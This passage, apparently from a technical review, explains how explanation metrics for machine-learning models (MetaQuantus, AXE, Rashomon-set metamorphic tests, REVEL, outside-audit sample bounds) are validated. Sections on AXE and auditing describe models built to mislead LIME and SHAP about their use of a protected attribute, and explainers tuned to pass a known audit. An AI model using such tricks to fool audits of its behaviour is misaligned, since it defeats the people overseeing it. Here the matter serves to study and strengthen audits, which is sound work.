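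Alpha can be low even when the metric is sound, since different explainers may really be better on different pictures. But when alpha is low, an explainer's average score, however precise, is of little use for predicting whether it will be the best one for the next picture.

Tomsett and colleagues also included a negative control, an edge detector that marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. In one test, they deleted pixels by replacing them with the average colour, starting with the least important. A good explanation should keep the network's output high for longest. The edge detector had one of the two best scores because it rates flat areas of colour as unimportant, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, ranked last in this test, but it ranked first when they started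 with the most important pixels instead.

SHAP's scores under the two deletion orders were also strongly correlated across pictures (0.77). A high score is good in one test and bad in the other, so if the correlation uses the raw scores, SHAP tended to do well in one test on the same pictures where it did badly in the other. Perhaps both scores mostly reflect how easily the network's confidence drops for a given picture. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one model, not as a general verdict on these metrics.

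Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found higher agreement with a different kind of metric. They arranged four photographs in a square, with two showing the class to be explained, and checked where the attributions fell. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls on those two photographs. On ImageNet pictures, its agreement (alpha) was 0.71 for the network ResNet50 and 0.56 for VGG11. When the photographs showed two similar breeds of mountain dog, these values dropped to 0.25 and 0.14.

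The same experiments show that a high alpha can mean little. Sensitivity, another of their metrics, measures what share of the attribution on the correct photographs is positive. On the mountain dogs, its alpha was 0.98 for ResNet50, although the explainers could hardly separate the breeds. An explainer that rarely gives negative attributions scores close to 1 on sensitivity wherever its positive attributions fall, so the metric probably ranked explainers by how often they give negative ones. Fresz and colleagues point out that a single-pixel explanation could get perfect scores on their metrics while being useless to a person.

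### Changing the picture or the network

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics with MetaQuantus, a procedure that damages the picture or the network and then computes new explanations.

1. Make a minor change that leaves the predicted class the same, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel. The metric's scores and its ranking of the explainers should stay the same.
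2. Make a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, such as multiplying the network's weights by widely varying random numbers. The scores should change, and they should get worse.
3. Average four results, each between 0 and 1: the similarity of the scores after minor changes, the share of explainers that keep their rank, the dissimilarity of the scores after disruptive changes, and the share of scores that get worse.

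The next table gives results for five of the ten metrics on ImageNet, where Hedström and colleagues compared three explainers. The last row shows calculated values for a metric that returns random numbers.

| Metric | Overall score | Ranks kept after minor changes to the picture | Ranks kept after minor changes to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (a deletion test) | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
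| Sparseness | 0.636 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Complexity | 0.562 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Random numbers | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Faithfulness correlation was the best metric in Selbæk and Hammer's test, but here it has the lowest score of all ten. Each of the three explainers kept its place in the ranking about a third of the time, as it would if the rankings were random. The type of data is a likely reason. Selbæk and Hammer's datasets have between 5 and 57 features, so replacing 30% of them at random can greatly change both the prediction and the total attribution. Random sets of pixels scattered over a photograph are much more alike, so small accidental differences may dominate the correlation. An auditor therefore can't assume that a metric validated on tabular data also works on images.

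A flawless metric would usually get an overall score of about 0.88 from MetaQuantus instead of 1. This is because MetaQuantus measures similarity by the average p-value of a Wilcoxon test, which is about 0.5 when a change has no systematic effect. The assumption that a disruptive change makes scores worse is also doubtful for faithfulness metrics. A network with scrambled weights still computes something, and a good explainer may describe it as faithfully as it described the original network. Damaging the explanation directly avoids this problem.

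### Explanations known to be correct

A negative control should be paired with a positive one, a correct explanation that a sound metric must score well. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024), Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained decision trees on two artificial image datasets. Because anyone can see how a decision tree reaches its prediction, they took the explanations from the trees themselves and computed four fidelity metrics on them. They designed one experiment to produce fewer unfamiliar inputs than usual, so that such inputs would affect the scores less. According to Selbæk and Hammer's summary, several widely used metrics failed to give the correct scores even under these conditions, which would make their rankings unreliable.

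This is strong evidence against a metric only if the explanation and the metric concern the same thing. Suppose a decision tree predicts "yes" if feature 1 is present, and otherwise checks feature 2 and predicts "yes" if that is present. For an input with both features, the tree uses only feature 1, but removing feature 1 doesn't change the prediction. A deletion test would therefore score feature 1 as unimportant, which is correct about the effect of removing it but wrong about which feature the tree used.

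### Stability compared with random attributions

Random explanations can also provide a reference point for stability scores, which are otherwise hard to interpret. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, count how many of an explainer's top features have a dependable order. They run the explainer 50 times on the same row and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. The distance between two features is

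d = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher),

where each curve is the density of one feature's attribution and one takes the lower or higher curve at every point. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all at least 0.9 apart. For two bell curves of equal width, this requires averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart, in which case a single run would put the features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

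Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and DiCE with an explainer that returns new random attributions on every run. DiCE looks for altered inputs that would change the prediction. The table gives, for a random forest, the share of rows on which the random attributions were at least as stable as those from each of the three methods.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 18% | 0% | 96% |
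| Diabetes | 10% | 0% | 34% |
| Heart disease | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| Mobile phones | 0% | 2% | 82% |

Comparing the explainers with each other shows that DiCE is less stable than LIME and SHAP. A random baseline is needed to show that DiCE's feature order is often no more dependable than chance, and that even SHAP does no better than chance for about one in six heart patients.

The baseline cannot detect an explainer that is consistently wrong. Random attributions drawn once and returned on every run would be perfectly stable, and Conti and colleagues note that a completely unfaithful explainer can reach the maximum. SHAP's perfect results on the churn and diabetes data likewise mean only that its attributions were practically identical in every run. Conversely, a faithful explainer gets a low k if the most important features really are about equally important. The distance d can also mislead.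 If two features have the same average attribution but one varies twelve times as much as the other, d exceeds 0.9, although neither feature ranks above the other.

### Errors that can reverse an audit

A sound metric can still give the wrong result if there is a mistake elsewhere in the audit. For example, someone might accidentally use LIME's sign-reversed coefficients, and an audit that measured only stability and complexity would never reveal the error. Selbæk and Hammer now check for it automatically by fitting LIME to a black box whose output always rises with one feature and confirming that the feature's coefficient is positive.

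For tree classifiers from the Python library scikit-learn, TreeSHAP's attributions are on the probability scale, while an auditor may expect log-odds. Suppose a forest predicts a probability of 0.5 on average and 0.9 for one applicant. The attributions add up to 0.4, but the difference in log-odds is 2.2. Someone who checked the total on the log-odds scale would conclude that TreeSHAP had failed, although every attribution was correct.

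Converting the forest's predictions to log-odds creates a different problem, because forests often return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. The auditor has to replace these with slightly less extreme values. Replacing 0 with 0.001 gives log-odds of −6.9, while 0.000001 gives −13.8. On one dataset, 60% of the predictions were exactly 0 or 1, and the R² of the summed PDP curves was −2.11 because of the replacement value. Selbæk and Hammer therefore explain probabilities instead, and advise anyone who uses log-odds to report how many predictions are exactly 0 or 1.

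Copying results by hand is another risk. Selbæk and Hammer found that several sentences in their paper still contained numbers from an earlier run after they had updated the tables. Their software now inserts every number into the text.

An auditor can also get the statistics wrong by counting repeated runs on one dataset as independent evidence. Selbæk and Hammer had 1,040 combinations of real dataset, black box and random split. But each split uses 75% of the rows for training, so any two splits of a dataset share about three quarters of their training data, and the four black boxes learn from the same rows. The main comparisons therefore use one average per dataset, which leaves 13 observations.

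Some of their exploratory results show what happens without this step. Over all combinations and explainers, the rank correlation between their metric and infidelity is only 0.12, yet the published p-value is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. With 13 independent observations, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.7. The image audit that favoured LIME has a similar limitation because it used one trained network per dataset. Testing more pictures could not show whether a second network trained on the same data would give the same result.

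## What can an audit establish when the correct explanation is unknown?

A metric that detects damaged explanations may still not show which of two undamaged ones is correct. An auditor would need the correct explanation to decide, and researchers have tried several substitutes for it. Some construct a problem whose correct explanation they know. Others check whether the features an explanation ranks highest predict the black box's output on real data, or whether explanations of several similar models match those models' behaviour.

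### Ground truth by construction

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the trained model's prediction. In the example of the wolves and huskies, the animal determined the label, but the model relied on the snow. Auditing an explainer requires knowing which features influenced the prediction, but someone who creates a synthetic dataset controls only which features determine the label.

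*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) assumes a correct explanation for each image. The images show circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Because the backgrounds are unrelated to the class, the paper treats the shape's pixels as the correct explanation and counts any attribution to the background as an error. Counting background attribution as an error is reasonable, but the network may not use the whole shape. It could tell a triangle from a circle by a single corner, and an explainer that correctly highlighted only that corner would score lower for omitting the rest of the shape.

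Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, object that all such datasets assume the network learned what the designers intended. They instead treat the Shapley value as the true attribution and measure how far other explainers deviate from it. But this replaces the original assumption with another, that the Shapley value is correct. In the sickness example, their method would count narrow LIME's −0.85 as an error, although that value correctly describes the model near that patient.

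*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that attributions derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for handcrafted models, because an imperfectly trained model may not follow the rule that generated the data. AttributionLab's hand-set network meets this condition. However, an explainer that succeeds on a handcrafted model may fail on a trained network, where features interact in ways nobody designed. Results from one trained model may not hold for another either. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which includes a benchmark of constructed tabular tasks, tested only one neural network architecture and warns that results could differ for tree-based models and for real data.

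Because a linear model's coefficients are known, some benchmarks use them as the correct explanation for every row. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this rewards an explainer for giving every row the same explanation. That is a fault if an attribution is meant to measure a feature's contribution to one prediction, which can vary between rows, but not if it is meant to measure a slope, which is the same everywhere in a linear model. SHAP computes contributions, so scoring it against coefficients penalises it even when it computes those contributions correctly.

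Rawal and colleagues also show that the usual agreement metrics do not reflect large differences between models, because they compare only the order and signs of the top features. For f = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, any explanation that gives both features positive attributions, with a larger one for x₁, gets a perfect score. The same explanation would also get a perfect score for coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01, where x₂ hardly matters, and for 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as x₁. A metric that compared the sizes of the attributions would distinguish these models, so the problem comes from using rankings, not from using ground truth.

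A more direct approach measures importance on the trained model itself. Remove one part of the input, and record the change in the output:

importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j).

The FunnyBirds dataset contains artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Its training set includes birds with missing parts, so test pictures with parts removed resemble the network's training data. The importance of each part is calculated from the network's own outputs, so it remains valid even if the network classifies poorly.

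Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this method to silhouettes, time series and tables. Their tabular data have three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the label is "yes" if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

They define a feature's importance as the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step, but other definitions are also reasonable. The table gives each feature's approximate share of the total importance under three definitions, for the row where all three features equal 1. The shares are for a network that has learned the rule, with a steep but smooth rise at the threshold.

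| Definition of importance | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by one step (the benchmark's ground truth) | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Set the feature to zero | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value, with zero as the background | 67% | 17% | 17% |

All three rows are correct. The benchmark's ground truth is almost exactly the network's slope multiplied by 0.01, so plain gradients should match it nearly by construction. Kernel SHAP, which replaces missing features with zero in these experiments, would lose points for computing the last row accurately. A constructed ground truth can therefore show when an explainer computes its own quantity badly, but only if it is based on the same definition of importance as the explainer.

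### AXE: predicting the black box from the top features

Rawal and colleagues propose a metric called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) that needs no correct explanation. They base it on three principles.

- Local contextualization: the metric should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
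- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

According to the AXE paper, comparing explanations to fixed coefficients violates the first two principles, and altering the input violates the third. AXE therefore uses only real rows and the classes that the black box predicts for them. It applies to binary classifiers for tabular data.

1. Take the explanation of one row and keep the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
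2. Using only these features, find the k rows most similar to the explained row.
3. Predict the black box's class for the explained row from its classes for those neighbours.
4. Do this for every row, each with its own top features, and report the share of correct predictions.

To avoid having to choose n, one can repeat the procedure for every possible n and take the area under the resulting curve.

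Suppose the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the black box predicts "yes" whenever x₁ is positive. If the explanation of a row at (2, 2) ranks x₁ first, the row's neighbours are other rows with x₁ near 2. The black box predicts "yes" for all of them, so AXE recovers the prediction. If the explanation ranks x₂ first, half of the neighbours come from the cluster around (−2, 2), where the prediction is "no", so the score is about 0.5. A metric that adds a little noise to the top feature could not distinguish these explanations, because the noise would rarely move the row across the boundary at x₁ = 0.

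The score for a single prediction can depend on very few rows of data. Rawal and colleagues scored four explanations of one diabetes prediction, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP got 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Each neighbour accounts for 0.2 of the score, so SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients comes from a single patient.

The larger comparison of AXE with eight earlier metrics uses four datasets about credit, income and reoffending. The black boxes are a logistic regression and a neural network, and the seven explainers are LIME, SHAP, four gradient methods and one that returns random attributions. Six of the earlier metrics measure agreement with a model's coefficients, so they work only for the logistic regression. The other two are the prediction gaps on important and on unimportant features.

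The random explainer served as a negative control. None of the earlier metrics reliably separated it from the real explainers, and the two prediction gaps ranked it particularly high. AXE gave broadly similar results with 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbours. Rawal and colleagues present these results only as charts of standardised scores, which don't show whether a metric separates the explainers widely or barely, so it is hard to tell how far above random attributions AXE places the real explainers.

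The published AXE algorithm also doesn't exclude the explained row from its own neighbours. With one neighbour and a continuous feature, the row would be matched to itself, so the prediction would always be right and every explanation would score 1. Any reimplementation should leave that row out.

AXE's main limitation is that it tests whether features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. Suppose a lender's model uses only the postcode, and postcode is strongly correlated with ethnicity in the data. An explanation that names ethnicity will score almost as well as the correct one. To tell which feature the model uses, an auditor would have to change one without changing the other, which usually means creating the unrealistic inputs that the third principle rules out. Because AXE avoids such inputs, it cannot separate strongly correlated features.

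AXE can also miss joint effects. Suppose two symptoms each occur independently in half of all patients, and a model answers "yes" when a patient has exactly one of them. Neither symptom alone predicts the answer, so with n = 1, the correct explanation would score no better than a random one. AXE also ignores signs, so reversing every sign in an explanation doesn't change its score.

### Checking explanations across similar models

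Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, forming what researchers call a Rashomon set. An auditor can use this set to check whether explanations differ when the models behave differently and match when they behave alike.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies AXE's principles to this problem. Its main evidence repeats an experiment from the 2025 paper, with the same numbers, so it isn't a second confirmation. The black-box models in this experiment base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or gender, but behave differently on unrealistic inputs, which causes LIME or SHAP to identify a harmless feature instead. More generally, someone who knows which test an audit will use can build an explainer that looks faithful on that test.

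The researchers compared explanations that named the protected attribute with explanations that named a harmless one in ten cases, covering data on credit, reoffending and crime rates.

| Metric | Cases in which the correct explanation scored higher |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| Prediction gap, important features | 7 of 10 |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | 3 of 10 |

AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the misleading ones between 0.680 and 0.765. This is good evidence that AXE resists this manipulation. But it is an easy case, because the protected attribute alone determined the black box's decisions, so rows with the same value of that attribute nearly always have the same prediction.

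Rawal and colleagues want explanations to reveal when two models reach similar predictions by different mechanisms. AXE can detect such a difference only where the predictions differ. If one model uses age, another uses years of employment, and they agree on every row, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both models. This is an advantage when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs, as in the experiment, but a disadvantage when they rely on different but correlated features.

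Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, use a technique from software testing. One can test a program that computes sines without knowing any correct value, for example by checking that sin(x) = sin(π − x). They propose five relations of this kind for explanations:

1. Shifting the top-ranked feature changes the prediction more than shifting the lowest-ranked one by the same amount.
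2. If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction.
3. If two models have different top features, each model is more sensitive to its own.
4. Shifting a feature with almost no attribution changes neither the prediction nor the explanation by much.
5. The effects of shifting the top two features are in proportion to their attributions.

They trained 85 models on California house prices (8 features) and another 85 on ratings of red wine (11 features). They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine, and tested the explanations on 50 rows from each dataset. The table shows how often each relation failed.

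| Relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top feature against lowest | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| 2. Same top feature, same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 3. Different top features | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| 4. Unimportant features | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5. Proportional effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Relation 3 fails about as often as it would by chance. It sets a condition for each of the two models. If each condition held at random half of the time, both would hold in a quarter of cases, and the relation would fail in 75%. So when SHAP gives two of these models different top features, this is hardly any evidence that the models rely on different features. Spieker and colleagues likewise suspect that such differences often come from the explainer. The differences are also uncommon, occurring in only 10 to 12% of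 the pairs.

LIME named the same top feature for nearly every wine model on nearly every row. One feature may really dominate in all 27 models, or LIME may hide differences between them. Spieker and colleagues leave this open, but the shifts they made for relation 1 could help, because they show directly which feature moves each model's prediction most. The models are also less varied than one might expect from their number. All 16 housing models use gradient boosting and are probably four variants trained with four random seeds each.

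A failed relation doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂, where both features average zero, and a row with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 3. The exact Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, but shifting x₁ changes the output twice as much as shifting x₂ by the same amount. The correct SHAP explanation therefore fails relations 1 and 5. LIME reports slopes, which match these tests better. This may be why it failed relation 5 less often on the housing data. Spieker and colleagues describe the relations as tests of consistency, not correctness, and treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

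### How many cases must an outside auditor see?

Most of these tests require running the black box on inputs that the auditor chooses. Job applicants, or an organisation that represents them, can't do this because they see only the company's decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many decisions, with their explanations, they would have to pool to check the explanations.

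In this setting, an explanation of x consists of a simple classifier g and a region R around x in which g is supposed to imitate the black box f. The local loss is the share of real cases in the region on which they disagree:

L(x) = P[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ].

The auditor chooses a limit γ, say 10%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. The auditor has n randomly drawn cases, with the black box's decision and the explanation for each.

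The difficulty depends on locality (λ), which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define as the smallest share of the population that falls inside any explanation's region. Checking an explanation requires other cases from its region. If a region contains one case in a million and the auditor has 10,000 cases, the expected number of other cases in that region is about 0.01, so the auditor almost certainly has nothing to compare g with.

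One might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this cannot work in general. For every auditing procedure, there is a black box and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third whenever the number of cases is no more than

c / (ε · λ^(1 − c′ε)).

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c and c′ are constants. When ε is small, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Pooling fails in this construction because fewer than about 1/ε cases from a region give no information about whether that region's explanation is good.

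They also describe a procedure that works when the regions are large enough. It splits the cases in two and uses one part to check the explanations of the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₂ is the tolerance for the estimated share and ε₁ is the relative tolerance around γ. If every region contains at least 1% of the population and both γ and ε₁ are 10%, the second term is already a million.

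With many features, an explanation may be accurate only over a very small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three spheres with the same centre, and the black box answers "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two. If a ball around a point on the outer sphere holds a fair share of the data, it also includes points from the other spheres, and no linear rule can separate the two answers well. They prove that a linear explanation there must be wrong on at least a sixth of its region unless the region contains at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 features and about one in 2 × 10²³ with 50, at which point nobody could ever collect enough cases from the region.

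The lower bound is for the worst case, so it does not show that every audit from outside will fail. The spheres are an invented example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of real images are just as local, but they do not measure the regions where those explanations apply. Their definition also excludes SHAP, because it is unclear what region a set of Shapley values would apply to.

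The bound does not limit an auditor who can run the black box, because the auditor can create as many altered copies inside a region as necessary, as LEAF and REVEL do. But the copies may be unlike any real case, and the manipulated models in the AXE experiment misled LIME and SHAP on unrealistic inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that companies would have to give an independent auditor more access to the model. They also stress that a low local loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient. For instance, a company could offer a rule based on a harmless feature that is closely correlated with the one its model uses.

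### Do bounded scores mean anything on their own?

Sevillano-García and colleagues claim that REVEL's metrics provide "absolute information" about an explanation, so a score is meaningful even without another explainer to compare it with. They argue that because REVEL divides each distance by the largest possible one, 0 always means complete disagreement between g and f, and 1 means perfect agreement.

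This fixes the meaning of the two ends of the scale, but not of the values between them. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.93 and divides the rest equally among nine other classes. An uninformative g that gives every class 0.1 has a concordance of 0.17 if the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and 0.38 if it is the Euclidean distance. REVEL permits either distance. If the network also gave every class 0.1, the same g would have a concordance of 1.

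Sevillano-García and colleagues are more cautious in their guidelines for reading the scores than in the paper's general claim. They recommend prescriptivity mainly for comparing explainers, and note that robustness describes the explainer, not any particular explanation. They want concordance and fidelity to be close to 1 but don't say how close.

A low score is better evidence against an explanation than a high score is for it. With two classes, a concordance of 0.3 means that g is off by 0.7 on the probability of the prediction it is supposed to explain. An auditor can therefore reject g as a description of that prediction without knowing the correct explanation. The attributions could still be right, because the whole error might be in the constant term. The table applies the same reasoning to each metric, assuming that the code is correct.

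| Metric | What a very low score refutes | What a high score still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | That g predicts f at the explained instance | Any attributions at all, with a suitable constant |
| Local fidelity | That g predicts f on the tested copies | Attributions of zero, if f hardly changes on those copies |
| Prescriptivity | That g predicts f where g itself changes class | The right total effect, wrongly divided among the removed features |
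| Robustness | That one run of the explainer is dependable | The same error in every run |
| Conciseness | That a few features dominate the explanation | The wrong features dominating it |
| AXE | That the top features are enough to predict f's class on real rows | Features that f doesn't use but that are correlated with those it does |

Comparing a high score with the score of an uninformed explanation makes it more meaningful. A simple way to do this is

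(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is 0 for an explanation no better than the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. A fidelity of 0.95 becomes 0.5 if a flat g scores 0.90, 0 if it scores 0.95, and −1.5 if it scores 0.98.

AXE needs the same correction. Rawal and colleagues expect uninformative explanations to score about 0.5. In their manipulation experiment, explanations that named neither the protected attribute nor the planted harmless one scored about 0.53 on the reoffending data, but 0.78 to 0.79 on the crime-rate data, slightly above the misleading explanations. The crime-rate scores may be high because most rows had the same prediction or because many of the features are correlated with race. If scores were rescaled so that these uninformative explanations got 0 and a perfect explanation got 1, a score of 0.79 would become roughly 0 on the crime-rate data and 0.55 on the reoffending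 data.

If REVEL's concordance and fidelity scores were both exactly 1, an auditor would know the effect of greying each patch alone, but nothing about greying two patches together. On a 64-patch picture, g has 65 coefficients for each class, and the two metrics together test it on 65 pictures, so perfect scores would require each patch's coefficients to reproduce the effect of greying that patch alone. The flat explanation of the three-patch picture could therefore get both scores perfect and still miss the dogs.
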